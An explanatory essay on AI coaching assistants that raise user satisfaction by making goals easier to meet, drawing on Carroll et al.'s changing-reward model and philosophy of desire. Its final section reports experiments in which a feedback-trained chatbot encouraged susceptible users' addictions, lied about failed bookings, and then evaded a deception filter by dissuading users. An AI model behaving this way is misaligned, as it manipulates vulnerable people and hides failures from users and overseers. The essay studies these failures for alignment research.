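# AI coaches asked to change a user's habits, and the shortcut of making the goal easier to satisfy

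## What does a person ask for when asking an assistant to change their habits?

A coaching assistant is an AI system that a user has asked to help change their habits or desires. People use these assistants to exercise more, eat differently, study regularly or give up smoking. The user usually also judges whether the assistant has done well. An assistant whose score depends on the user's satisfaction can raise that score by helping them change. It can also raise it by taking the satisfaction shortcut, which is to leave the user much as they were and make their goal easier to satisfy.

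A woman who walks about 4,000 steps a day might ask an assistant to get her to 8,000 and to make her want to walk, because she now goes out mostly from guilt. Her coach can change five things. Her behaviour is what she does, such as walking 4,000 steps on a Tuesday. A habit is behaviour that has become routine, such as going for a walk after lunch without having to decide to. Her desires are what she feels inclined to do, and they can differ from her behaviour: she might walk every day and hate it, or long to walk and stay on the sofa. The target is the level she aims at, 8,000 steps. The standard is the rule for what counts as success, such as whether an hour of gardening counts as walking.

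The requested change is the change in behaviour or desire that the user asked for, as she understood it when asking. She uses the target and the standard to tell whether the coaching has worked, and did not ask for either to change. The original standard is both of these as she stated them before the assistant had any influence on her, here 8,000 steps a day by her phone's count. Any later change to either is a goal revision. The term does not imply blame, since a user can have a good reason to revise a goal, such as a sprained ankle.

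### What coaching assistants do in late 2026

Google's Health Coach is a current example. Google describes it as a paid feature, built on Gemini models, that supports fitness, nutrition, sleep and mindfulness habits, and warns users not to take its guidance as medical advice. Google set its worldwide release for 19 May 2026, according to Android Authority's *Google Health Coach is officially here to replace generic fitness advice*. Li (2026), in *Google Health 5.11 rolling out with Fitbit Air Health Guardian*, reported a sizeable update to the app on 23 October.

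Google's *A new, personal health coach is coming to Fitbit*, which announced the preview version, describes an opening conversation about the user's goals, preferences and equipment, followed by a fitness plan with numerical targets that progress from week to week. Google says the coach can draw on fitness and sleep measurements, nutrition and menstrual-cycle tracking, location, local weather and medical records if the user chooses to share them. The user can also ask it questions at any hour.

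Android Authority reported two features that bear on the walker's case. A user with a sore knee, or one travelling without a gym, can ask the coach to rearrange the week. A user whose watch missed a short uphill walk can tell the coach about it, and the app records the walk. Both features are sensible, and a coach without them would be maddening. But they also mean that the target can change during a chat, and that the record of success depends partly on what the user reports.

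Academic prototypes follow human coaching practice more closely. *GPTCoach* (Jörke, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) describes a human health coach as someone who forms a partnership with the client, helps to set suitable goals, holds the client to account and gives feedback. The researchers interviewed 12 health professionals and 10 potential clients, and concluded that an automated coach should draw plans out of the client instead of prescribing them, fit its advice to the client's circumstances, and keep a supportive, non-judgemental tone. Their chatbot conducted the opening interview of an established coaching programme. It used motivational interviewing, a counselling style that elicits the client's own reasons for change, looked up data from the client's wearable device, and then wrote an activity plan.

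The same group's later app, Bloom, adds weekly plans in the user's calendar, reminders and regular check-ins by chat, according to *An AI Health Coach Could Change Your Mindset* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Bloom's coach, a cartoon bee named Beebo, also praises users and sympathises with them.

There are good reasons for a coach and client to set goals together, but doing so can make it harder to track what the client originally wanted. The walker may arrive wanting 8,000 steps and leave a friendly first conversation with a plan for 6,000. The app would then store 6,000 as her goal, and every later progress report would use that number, which the coach helped choose, instead of her original standard of 8,000.

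### Wanting to want to walk

The walker wants her desire to walk to outweigh her desire to sit down more often. If it were already strong enough, she would have little use for a coach. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt provided terms for this in 1971. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke or go for a walk. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. Frankfurt defines a person's will as the first-order desire that actually moves her to act. A second-order volition is her desire for a particular first-order desire to be her will.

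Frankfurt used the case of a doctor who treats addicts to show that a person can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. The doctor wants to crave the drug so that he can understand his patients better, but he has no wish for the craving to make him take it. The walker, by contrast, wants her desire to walk to get her out of the house, and a desire that left her on the sofa would be no use to her. On Frankfurt's analysis, she must already have some desire to walk, since she could not coherently want it to move her if it did not exist. Her coach can therefore work with that desire from the first day.

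Her request therefore expresses a second-order desire. The part about wanting to walk does so explicitly. The part about 8,000 steps usually does too, because people seldom ask for help with their own conduct unless they want their current desires to stop determining what they do. But someone whose insurer pays for steps, for example, might want the count and not care how she feels about walking, in which case she is asking only for a change in behaviour.

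Frankfurt's best-known illustration compares two drug addicts who have the same physical addiction and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it. He wants to act on his desire to abstain, but never does. The wanton addict may feel pulled both ways, but he does not care which desire he acts on, so he would not ask a coach for help. Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, who is delighted with his addiction and would not want to lose the craving.

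Suppose the unwilling addict goes to a coach. The coach could help him weaken the craving or resist it, but could also persuade him to like his addiction. He would then be a willing addict, taking exactly as much of the drug as before. Frankfurt held that a person exercises freedom of the will by bringing the will into line with second-order volitions, and Pomona College's course notes on his article include the question of whether it matters how that agreement comes about. It matters a great deal for a coach, because the addict asked for help with his craving and the coach would have removed his objection to it instead. Frankfurt's theory partly answers the question. The willing addict takes the drug freely, but his will is still not free, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to.

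A harder question in the Pomona College notes is whether second-order desires always express what a person really wants. Someone raised to be ashamed of resting may want to be rid of a healthy inclination to rest, and might be freer if they followed it. So identifying the walker's request as a second-order desire explains what she asked for, but she may still have been unwise to ask for it.

### The satisfaction shortcut

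The psychologist William James had written down the arithmetic of the shortcut in 1890, in a discussion of why people feel proud or ashamed of themselves. Success alone could not explain it. The second-best boxer in the world may be miserable, because he has staked everything on being the best, while a weakling who never tried to fight feels no shame at all. James himself minded if other people knew more psychology than he did, and was quite content to know no Greek. He proposed a fraction:

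Self-esteem = Success / Pretensions

Pretensions here are what a person claims or attempts to be. The fraction rises when the numerator grows or the denominator shrinks. The walker starts at 4,000 steps out of an intended 8,000, or 0.5. The value rises to 1 if she comes to walk 8,000 steps, or if she keeps walking 4,000 and comes to think of that as her goal.

William James defined self-esteem as success divided by pretensions, and he saw nothing wrong with raising it by lowering the pretensions. He thought giving up a pretension was as great a relief as fulfilling it, and wrote warmly of the day when people stop striving to be young or slender. If the walker had asked to feel better about the walking she already does, a target of 4,000 steps would be a complete success. But she asked to walk more, which James's fraction doesn't measure.

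The satisfaction shortcut raises the user's satisfaction by changing the target, the standard or the user's feelings about falling short, instead of the habit the user asked to change. Its main forms affect different parts of James's fraction. Lowering the target shrinks the denominator. Loosening the standard inflates the numerator. If the coach credits the walker with 2,000 steps for pottering in the kitchen, her count rises to 6,000 out of 8,000 although she has walked no further. Talking the user out of the goal removes the pretension altogether, so that missing it bothers her no more than not knowing Greek bothered James.

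Soothing the discontent acts directly on the feeling and leaves both numbers unchanged. James allowed for this too. He observed that each person has an average tone of self-regard that does not depend on the facts, and that self-esteem rises and falls from day to day for reasons that seem bodily rather than rational.

| Form | Exercise | Diet | Study | Addiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering the target | 8,000 steps a day become 4,500 | Five portions of vegetables become two | A chapter each evening becomes three pages | No cigarettes becomes ten a day |
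| Loosening the standard | Cooking dinner counts as walking | Potato crisps count as a vegetable | Rereading notes counts as solving problems | Cigarettes from a friend's packet do not count |
| Soothing the discontent | "Plenty of people walk less than you" | "You had a hard day and you deserved it" | "One bad mock exam tells you nothing" | Warm praise for admitting a relapse, and no plan for the next craving |
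| Talking the user out of the goal | Walking is not for everyone | Life is too short for diets | The qualification hardly matters | After forty years there is no point in quitting |

Several of these moves could also be good coaching. Cutting down to ten cigarettes a day may be a step toward quitting, and comforting a smoker after a relapse may make them more willing to try again the next morning. The definition depends mostly on the words "in place of", and it is rarely possible to tell from a single message whether they apply.

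Stanford HAI reported that some users of Bloom told its makers the coach had helped them see that even gardening or moving around the kitchen can count as exercise. For a user who wanted to be physically active, that may well correct too narrow an idea of exercise. But the same remark would loosen the standard for the walker, who named a number of steps and wanted to enjoy walking.

### Training and scoring on satisfaction

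A coach can arrive at the shortcut without intending to cheat if its developer trains or scores it on a satisfaction signal, such as ratings, reported contentment or the share of plans completed. Developers have good reasons to use these signals. A rating arrives within seconds, whereas a changed habit takes months to show and someone has to go back and check. A coach also can't help people who can't stand using it. TechRadar's *It 'inanely comments on things you've already done'* reported that plenty of users wanted to hide Google's coach and that an update had let them do so.

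In rough outline, training on ratings starts with the assistant producing several replies to the same message and people marking which they prefer. The developer trains a second program on these marks to predict how well people will like a new reply. The developer then adjusts the assistant in small steps, over a great many examples, to make replies with a high predicted rating more likely.

Suppose the walker writes at nine in the evening that she has managed 3,900 steps and feels bad about it. The assistant could ask what got in the way and suggest ten minutes round the block, or it could tell her that rest matters too and that she is doing really well. If tired people tend to prefer the comforting reply, training will make such replies more common for all users. If they prefer the reply that gets them moving, the same training will produce a better coach. The outcome depends on what users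 reward at the moment of rating, because nobody counts their steps during training.

A developer can get a similar result without retraining anything, by comparing two versions of a coach and keeping the one with the better score. A coach can raise the share of plans completed by writing easier plans, even though this score looks safer than a rating because it refers to behaviour. Suppose the walker's daily counts over a week are 3,200, 3,800, 4,100, 4,600, 3,500, 5,200 and 3,600, which average 4,000. With the same walks, she would meet a plan of 8,000 steps a day on none of the seven days and a plan of 3,500 on six of them, or 86 per cent.

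Outsiders cannot easily tell how much commercial coaches depend on signals of this kind. Google says it invested heavily in quality and personalisation based on user feedback, which Android Authority put at over a million pieces from more than 500,000 preview users. Neither statement shows that Google trained the coach on ratings, because it could have used the feedback to fix bugs. Google also evaluated the coach for safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation. Helpfulness is the closest of these to the change a user asks for, but depending on how Google scores it, it could mean that users changed their habits or that they found the replies helpful.

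## How can a coach raise satisfaction without bringing about the change?

A developer who scores a coach on the user's satisfaction has to decide when to ask her about it. A user who wants to walk more may judge the coach's advice one way on the day she hears it and another way three months later. The coach will have been talking to her throughout those months, and if it can change how she judges its work, it can raise its score without getting her to walk any further.

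Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of this problem and introduced it with an invented case. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. Her assistant's developer trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and even supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied and approves of the way the assistant has influenced her. Alice as she was at the start might have been horrified. (In another version she later asks for fast food after telling the assistant to refuse such requests, which is a conflict between her wishes at two times and would arise even if the assistant had not influenced her.)

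A survey of Alice at the end would find nothing wrong, because she isn't pretending to be happy, and the assistant need not have lied to her. But the case is a thought experiment about what training on future satisfaction could reward, so it doesn't show how often real assistants behave like this.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of Carroll's co-authors, had already raised the general worry in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) explains that Russell thinks it is hopeless to write down everything people care about as a fixed goal for a machine. He proposed that machines should instead try to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. But a machine can satisfy a preference by changing either the world or the preference. Carroll and colleagues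 cite Russell for the warning that a system straightforwardly optimised for users' future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the last third of the book, lists this among the difficulties for Russell's proposal and reports that he thought designers could avoid it.

### A model in which the user's evaluations can change

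Computer scientists often describe a series of decisions as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores each time step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over the horizon, which is the number of time steps that count. The reward function stays the same throughout, so an ordinary MDP of the walker's coaching would assume that walking 5,000 steps a day is worth as much to her in June as in January, whatever her coach has said in between.

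Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption in their Dynamic Reward MDP. They add a set of cognitive states, written θ, which cover anything that affects how a person evaluates a transition, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that someone in cognitive state θ gives when action a takes the world from state s to state s′. The transition rule gives the next θ as well as the next s, so a single action can change both the user's situation and her opinion of it. For the walker, s is how much she walks, a is what the coach says to her, and θ includes her target. If the coach persuades her to lower her target to 4,000 steps, θ changes while s stays the same.

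Scoring a policy means adding up R_θ over all the steps, but the model doesn't specify which θ to use. The choice doesn't matter if one policy is best by every evaluation the person could come to hold. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous, meaning that the numbers alone don't determine what the system ought to do. Alice's situation is normatively ambiguous if at the start she favours encouragement for the whole period, but at the end she would favour soothing for all of it.

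*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites the model and suggests that rewarding an AI system for going against a user's true preferences is a failure of alignment. That seems right, but we can't apply it to Alice until someone decides which of her preferences are the true ones.

Better data about users would not remove the ambiguity. Carroll and colleagues found that it remained even when they assumed that the designer already knows every evaluation and how each action will change it. Developers face a harder problem in practice, because they have to estimate evaluations from things like ratings and clicks, and can easily mistake tiredness or a passing temptation for a settled preference.

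### Twelve weeks with two coaches

An invented example shows how much the choice of θ matters. The walker again starts at 4,000 steps a day with a target of 8,000. Her satisfaction in any week is James's fraction, her daily steps divided by her target.

Coach A keeps the target at 8,000 and gets her to add 400 steps each week until she reaches it. She walks 4,400 steps a day in week 1, which gives 0.55, and 8,000 in week 10, which gives 1. The first ten weeks add up to 7.75 and the last two add 2, for a total of 9.75. But coach A's nagging subtracts 0.1 a week, or 1.2 over the twelve weeks, which leaves 8.55.

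Coach B cuts the target to 4,000 at once and doesn't change how much she walks. Her satisfaction is then 1 every week, for a total of 12. By the original standard, each week scores only 0.5, for a total of 6. Coach A's total is 8.55 by either standard, because its target never changed.

| Weeks counted | Coach A | Coach B, by current satisfaction | Coach B, by the original standard |
|---|---|---|---|
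| 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.10 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 8.55 | 12 | 6.00 |

Coach A loses to B on current satisfaction because the walker spends nine weeks short of her target, and anyone who wants to change a habit has to go through some weeks like that. Even without the nagging, A would total 9.75 and still lose. By the original standard, A stays ahead unless the nagging lowers its score by more than 0.31 a week. It would still lead by that standard, 7.3 to 6, if the walker got stuck at 6,000 steps from week 5.

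The length of the trial also matters, though a longer trial doesn't always help. By the original standard, the two coaches are level after three weeks and A leads from the fourth. A developer could therefore use the right measure and, after a three-week trial, find no difference between a coach that works and one that has talked its user out of her goal. On current satisfaction, B leads from the first week and A never catches up, however long the trial runs. Once the walker has reached 8,000 steps, A scores 0.9 a week against B's 1 for as long as it keeps nagging. If it stops, the two score the same each week from then on, so A stays behind by the same amount.

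Carroll and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for finite, fully predictable situations in which the user has two possible evaluations, and the system can switch her from the original to the other but not back. If her long-run average satisfaction would be higher after the switch than under any policy that avoids it, and the horizon is long enough, then every policy that maximises current satisfaction makes the switch. The walker meets the condition if the nagging never ends, because she averages 1 a week with the lower target and at most 0.9 without it.

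They also describe three ways in which the length of the horizon can affect a system's incentive to influence the user:

- A system can't learn in training a form of influence that takes longer than the horizon. Gradually wearing down someone's ambition over two months is out of reach for a coach whose developer only ever counts a week.
- Influence can cost something at first and pay off later. Suppose the conversation in which coach B lowers the target upsets the walker, at a cost of 2 points. B then trails A for four weeks and overtakes it in the fifth, so a coach optimised over four weeks would leave her target alone and one optimised over five would cut it.
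- A long horizon can expose harm that a short one hides. Suppose that after week 12 the walker realises she is no fitter, and her satisfaction with coach B drops to 0.5 a week while A continues at 0.9. A then overtakes B in week 21.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the last of these effects with clickbait, which gets a click today but reduces trust later. Clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. A longer horizon helps only if the harm eventually lowers the score. Alice never becomes dissatisfied, so a longer horizon would make soothing her even more rewarding. The user's own foresight may also matter. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models users torn between impulse and reflection, and finds that such a user can steer an algorithm towards her real interests only if she looks far enough ahead.

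### Eight ways to score a coach

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that differ in which evaluation they use to score each time step. The table applies them to the walker's twelve weeks, assuming that without a coach she would keep walking 4,000 steps and wanting 8,000.

| Objective | Which evaluation scores each week | Coach A | Coach B | No coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one she holds that week | 8.55 | 12 | 6 |
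| Final reward | The one she holds at the end | 8.55 | 12 | 6 |
| Myopic reward | The current one, looking one week ahead | 0.45 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Initial reward | The one she held at the start | 8.55 | 6 | 6 |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | 8.55 if that is the original | 6 if that is the original | 6 if that is the original |
| Natural shifts reward | The one she would have held without the coach | 8.55 | 6 | 6 |
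| Constrained real-time reward | The current one, provided the coach has not influenced it | 8.55 | Forbidden | 6 |
| ParetoUD | All of them, and none may rate the coach below no coach | Depends on what extra steps are worth | Ties with no coach | Always allowed |

### Scoring by her current or final view

Real-time reward gives a coach an incentive to move its user into whatever frame of mind produces high marks. Its appeal is that the person living through a week seems the right judge of it. Carroll and colleagues constructed a case in which a person in her normal state gives the system 5 points for leaving her alone and 0 for influencing her. After being influenced, she marks everything more generously, giving 25 for being left alone and 20 for more influence. She prefers being left alone in both states, yet the policy with the highest real-time total influences her at every step but the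 last. Over twelve steps it collects 225 points, compared with 60 for always leaving her alone. A coach could exploit the same effect by putting its user in a good mood before asking for a rating.

Final reward counts her verdict at the end, not what she thought beforehand. The reason for considering it is that people often judge more wisely in hindsight. The 2 points of upset over the lowered target would count against coach B under real-time reward, but not under final reward if she has since come to accept the change. Carroll and colleagues expect final reward to give a system even more licence to influence people than real-time reward does.

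Myopic reward, which counts only the coming week, removes a coach's reason to make the user easier to please later, but it would still favor coach B, whose shortcut raises its score immediately. Even if the first week were still scored against the old target, B would score 0.5 and A only 0.45, because A's nagging starts immediately and most of its benefits come later. Myopic reward would also give a coach little reason to start anyone on a difficult plan.

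Ordinary products come close to these objectives, though nobody chose them. Carroll and colleagues liken training on a thumbs-up after each message in a long conversation to real-time reward, and training on a single rating at the end to final reward. The usual method for chatbots, in which people compare finished replies, resembles final reward if each fragment of text counts as a step, and myopic reward if the whole reply does. These comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions, such as that the system can infer the user's cognitive state from the conversation so far. Real training mixes the judgements of many people in many moods, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that an accidental mixture would strike the right balance either.

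### Holding the user to her original request

Initial reward seems to solve the problem for a coaching assistant. It scores the walker's coach by what the walker wanted when she asked for help, so coach B earns 6, the same score as having no coach. Her satisfaction with the new target doesn't affect the score. A developer could approximate this objective by interviewing users at the start, modeling what they want, and training the coach against that model over long simulated conversations.

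Unfortunately it also gives her no way to change her mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They imagine a developer who fits a therapy chatbot to what its user, Charlie, wants on the first day. If Charlie approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot will keep encouraging them, even if he would have come to question them later. Similarly, the walker's coach would keep pushing her to walk 8,000 steps after she had discovered swimming. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also objects to relying on a snapshot of someone's preferences, because it may misrepresent their longer-term commitments.

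Derek, the reluctant poet, is a harder case because his original wish is sincere. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, and his AI assistant could motivate him to, but if he becomes a poet he will hate it. The best policy under his initial evaluation is to get him writing and keep him writing for good, even though each step of this life is worth −10 under the evaluation he holds once he is a poet.

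Derek's case shows that initial reward doesn't guarantee that the assistant will leave the user's mind alone. The assistant has no incentive to make Derek hate poetry, but the only way to fulfil his ambition is to put him in a life that he will hate. Final reward does no better. The best policy under it is to encourage Derek at every step except the last, apparently so that he is ambitious again when he judges the outcome.

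A coach can also deliver the behaviour a user asked for in a way the user would never have agreed to. In an example that Carroll and colleagues admit is a little implausible, a user, also called Charlie, drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims to. His assistant can raise his target to three by frightening him about dehydration. He then drinks two, as he first wanted, so initial reward favours frightening him. But he has gone from −1, his mild disappointment at the start, to −5, because he is anxious and still missing his target.

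Under privileged reward, the designer chooses one evaluation as correct and scores everything by it. This works if the choice is good, but no general formula can make that choice. Carroll and colleagues show this with two cases that have the same numbers. In one, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. She gives her AI personal trainer 10 for leaving her there and −100 for nudging her to exercise. Once energised, she gives 100 for a nudge and −100 for being left alone. In the other, Bob gives the same scores to a system that can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Real-time reward favours influence in both cases once the horizon reaches three steps, since −100 + 100 + 100 is more than 3 × 10. Most people would be much happier about Diana's nudge than about Bob's conspiracies, but a scoring rule that uses only the numbers has to treat them alike. Distinguishing them requires other information,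 such as whether Diana had asked for a trainer.

### Forbidding influence

If the coach's influence on the user's evaluations is the problem, a designer could try to remove it with natural shifts reward, which scores the coach by the evaluations the user would have had if the coach had done nothing. This lets her change her mind in the ways she would have anyway, rather than holding her to her first-day evaluations. But people who try to change a habit alone often get discouraged. If the walker would have given up on 8,000 steps by week 4 without help, natural shifts reward would score the remaining weeks by the evaluations she would have had after giving up, even though she may have wanted a coach to keep her from getting discouraged. The designer also has to know what she would have wanted without the coach, which nobody can observe directly. And natural shifts reward still pushes Derek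 into poetry, since he would have kept his ambition if left to himself.

Constrained real-time reward is stricter. It uses her current evaluations, but allows only policies under which those evaluations develop as they would have without the coach. This rules out Coach B. It allows Coach A in the twelve-week example only because the example counts steps and leaves out her request to want to walk. A coach that met this request would change her evaluations, which the constraint forbids. In most of the cases Carroll and colleagues examined, doing nothing was the only optimal policy under this objective. They point out that beneficial influence may be the main purpose of teaching assistants and therapy chatbots, and the same goes for a coach.

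### Requiring every evaluation to agree

ParetoUD, an objective that Carroll and colleagues devised, allows a system to influence a person only if the policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD"), meaning that every evaluation the person could come to hold rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve by some evaluations without making it worse by others. Unlike objectives that add up changing evaluations, ParetoUD doesn't need to assume how much the walker's happiness on the first day counts relative to her happiness in week 12.

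Philosophers had already developed similar tests for nudges. As Carroll and colleagues recount, Paul and Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Alice's assistant would easily pass that test. Pettigrew objected that an illegitimate nudge can itself cause people to approve of it, and suggested that people should agree both before and after. Unambiguous desirability extends this requirement to a long series of nudges.

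The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career Taylor took up, but staying stuck is worst by every evaluation, so the system may encourage either one. Whether the walker gets any help depends on how she would value extra steps if she had settled for 4,000. Suppose she would value them in proportion, so that 8,000 steps were worth 2. By that evaluation, coach A totals 18.3, against 12 for no coach. Coach A also does better by her original standard, so it may go ahead. But if steps beyond her target would be worth nothing to her, coach A totals only 10.8 against 12, because all she would notice is the nagging. She doesn't hold that evaluation and may never hold it, yet it is enough to rule out the help she asked for.

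Coach B scores the same as doing nothing under both evaluations, since the walker takes 4,000 steps either way. The objective therefore doesn't penalize a coach for talking her out of her goal. She would surely object, because she has a second-order desire to keep caring about walking. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this as a limit of their model, in which people score what happens but cannot directly score a change in how they score. They suggest adding a way to do that.

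Unanimity can also permit unpleasant methods. In the dehydration case, ParetoUD selects the scare because Charlie would prefer drinking two units to drinking one under every evaluation he could hold. In the conspiracy, poet and personal-trainer cases, it permits only doing nothing, which is fine for Bob and Derek but of little use to someone who has hired a personal trainer.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that any objective either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny and use numbers they chose, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. They are still fairly hopeful, because people help each other through changes of mind without having solved this problem. A good human coach, for example, would presumably notice that Derek was miserable and talk to him about it.

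### Counting satisfied desires

Most of these objectives assume that more satisfaction is better, but they disagree about whose satisfaction to count. The British philosopher Derek Parfit criticized the counting itself in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984). The essay is part of *Reasons and Persons*, the book from which Carroll and colleagues adapted the reluctant poet example.

Parfit imagines telling you that he is about to make your life go better, and then injecting you with an addictive drug. From now on you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. The desire would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour, but he will give you ample supplies so that you never have to. The rest of your day will go on as before.

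On what Parfit calls Summative theories, how well your life goes is the sum of your fulfilled desires minus the sum of your unfulfilled ones, each weighted by its strength. Your desire not to be an addict goes unfulfilled, but it may be fairly weak, since the drug does you so little harm. If that desire counts for −2 a day and the fulfilled craving for +10, you gain 8 points every day for the rest of your life, and ought to thank the person who addicted you. Parfit thought this conclusion implausible, which seems right.

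A coach could do something similar without an injection. It might make the walker crave a gold star every evening, then award her one for opening the app. She would have more satisfied desires but walk no further. This adds a new desire that is easy to satisfy from the start, rather than making an existing one easier to satisfy, as lowering the target does.

Parfit shows that we can't discount the craving just because you would prefer not to have it. This matters for coaching because users so often come with desires they want to be rid of. Someone in great pain strongly wants not to be in that state, and would also prefer not to have this desire, because without it the state would not be painful. If unwanted desires didn't count, great pain couldn't be bad for anyone. A coach that ignored unwanted desires would have to treat a smoker's misery in the first week without cigarettes as irrelevant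 because he wished he didn't feel it.

Parfit preferred to count only global desires, which are about some part of one's life considered as a whole, or about all of it. For example, you would prefer not to become addicted, and once addicted you would prefer to be cured. On this view, your cravings don't count separately, because you already took them into account when you formed those preferences. A request for coaching usually expresses a global desire. The walker was thinking of the coming months when she asked for help, and she wanted help with, among other things, her wish to stay on the sofa at nine in the evening. Parfit's view is therefore a reason to give her request more weight than the rating she enters from the sofa.

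Parfit also distinguishes theories on which only your experience matters from the Success Theory, on which it matters whether your desires about your life are really fulfilled. If the coach loosens the standard by crediting the walker with steps she never took, and she believes the total, she may feel just as she would have after walking 8,000. But on the Success Theory her life has still gone worse, even if she never finds out.

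Global desires do not settle Alice's case, however. Parfit's addict regrets the drug for the rest of his life, so his views before and after the injection agree. Alice, by contrast, has no regrets, and if her assistant did its work thoroughly, her view of her life as a whole has changed along with her view of lunch. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a comparable case, in which a man loves his family, friends, philosophy and mountain biking and would be very well off without the pill he is offered, but the pill would raise his lifetime well-being by replacing the things he cares about.

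Parfit considered choices that nobody would regret either way. He could go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and be glad of his choice in both cases, so he suggests comparing how glad he would be. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed in, staying in gives him the better evening. For Alice, the comparison is between how she feels about her life now and how she would have felt if the assistant had helped her to eat well. She might have been far gladder, in which case the soothing served her badly even though she is content with it. Her ratings can't reveal this, because they cover only the life she got.

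A coach that was good enough at soothing Alice could make her very glad, and then the comparison would favour the shortcut. Parfit describes another kind of theory, on which some things, such as being deceived or manipulated, are bad for people whatever they want. On such a theory, if Alice's assistant manipulated her, that would be bad for her however happy she became. But a coach that worked from a list of what is good for people would not need her request, and might try to change the habits of someone who had never asked.

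## Do assistants learn to take the shortcut?

Carroll and colleagues proved, for simple cases, that a coach scored on user satisfaction can raise its score by making the user easier to satisfy. Their proof doesn't establish that training will produce a coach that does this, or that the coaches people now use behave this way. Experiments give fairly convincing evidence about training, but the evidence about existing products is thin.

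### Training on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that had already been through safety training, on ratings from simulated users. On most tasks, a second copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, which in most runs meant ten of each from every 160. They trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the thumbs-up ones and fewer like the thumbs-down ones, then collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

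For the counselling task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, wrote thousands of backgrounds for people struggling with smoking, drinking, gambling, overeating and eight other problems. Each user described a temptation, and the simulator gave higher ratings to replies that supported giving in to it. Before training, the chatbot's advice was almost always sensible. Within a few rounds it was encouraging users to give in, and its advice became more extreme as training continued. One invented user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy more cards. The trained chatbot called this a temporary loan and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory.

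Every simulated user in that version rewarded bad advice, but real people in counselling often value being told a hard truth. So the researchers made only some users susceptible. These users' background notes described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the simulator rewarded the chatbot for encouraging bad habits only when it was talking to them. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' bad habits while advising everyone else properly.

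The researchers showed how closely this depended on the notes by giving a trained chatbot the same fictional restaurant owner twice. He had been off methamphetamine for three days and was thinking of taking a little to get through the week at work, then quitting again after payday. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, it told him that he needed the drug to keep his job and that quitting after payday was a great idea. When they described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family, it disputed that he needed the drug for work. The first answer endorsed his own proposal to lower the target from staying clean now to staying clean later.

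In another version of the experiment, the only sign that a user was susceptible was unrelated to character. The susceptible half liked red things, and the other half liked blue. The chatbot learned this distinction faster than it had learned to look for gullibility. When the researchers removed every difference from the opening messages, it could still tell which users were susceptible by talking to them, though it made more mistakes. In that version, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the rest.

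A developer could easily miss behaviour like this. If 2% of users are susceptible, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Average satisfaction won't reveal it either, because it goes up.

### A booking assistant that argued against the trip

Another task involved booking flights, hotels, restaurants and shows. It was unrelated to habits, but it produced the clearest laboratory case of an assistant talking a user out of a goal.

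The user asked for a booking and supplied the details. The assistant called a booking tool, which returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, and with training it learned three ways to avoid doing so. It could claim that the booking had gone through, act as though it had not yet tried, perhaps by asking for more information, or question whether the user should make the booking at all, for example by asking whether they were sure about going to New York in this weather.

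To stop the lying, the researchers used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant no longer learned to claim false bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. The second model often let these conversations through, even though the researchers had shown it the failed tool calls and told it that hiding an error from the user was an example of deception.

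The filter's mistake is understandable, because a friend might well ask whether you want to visit New York in February, and nothing in the question shows that it came from a failed database connection. A coach whose plan has failed can ask a similar question. If the walker is still at 4,000 steps after a month, the coach can tell her that its plan isn't working, or it can ask whether 8,000 was ever a sensible goal. Questioning the goal would sometimes be good advice, but she would have no way of knowing why the coach had done it.

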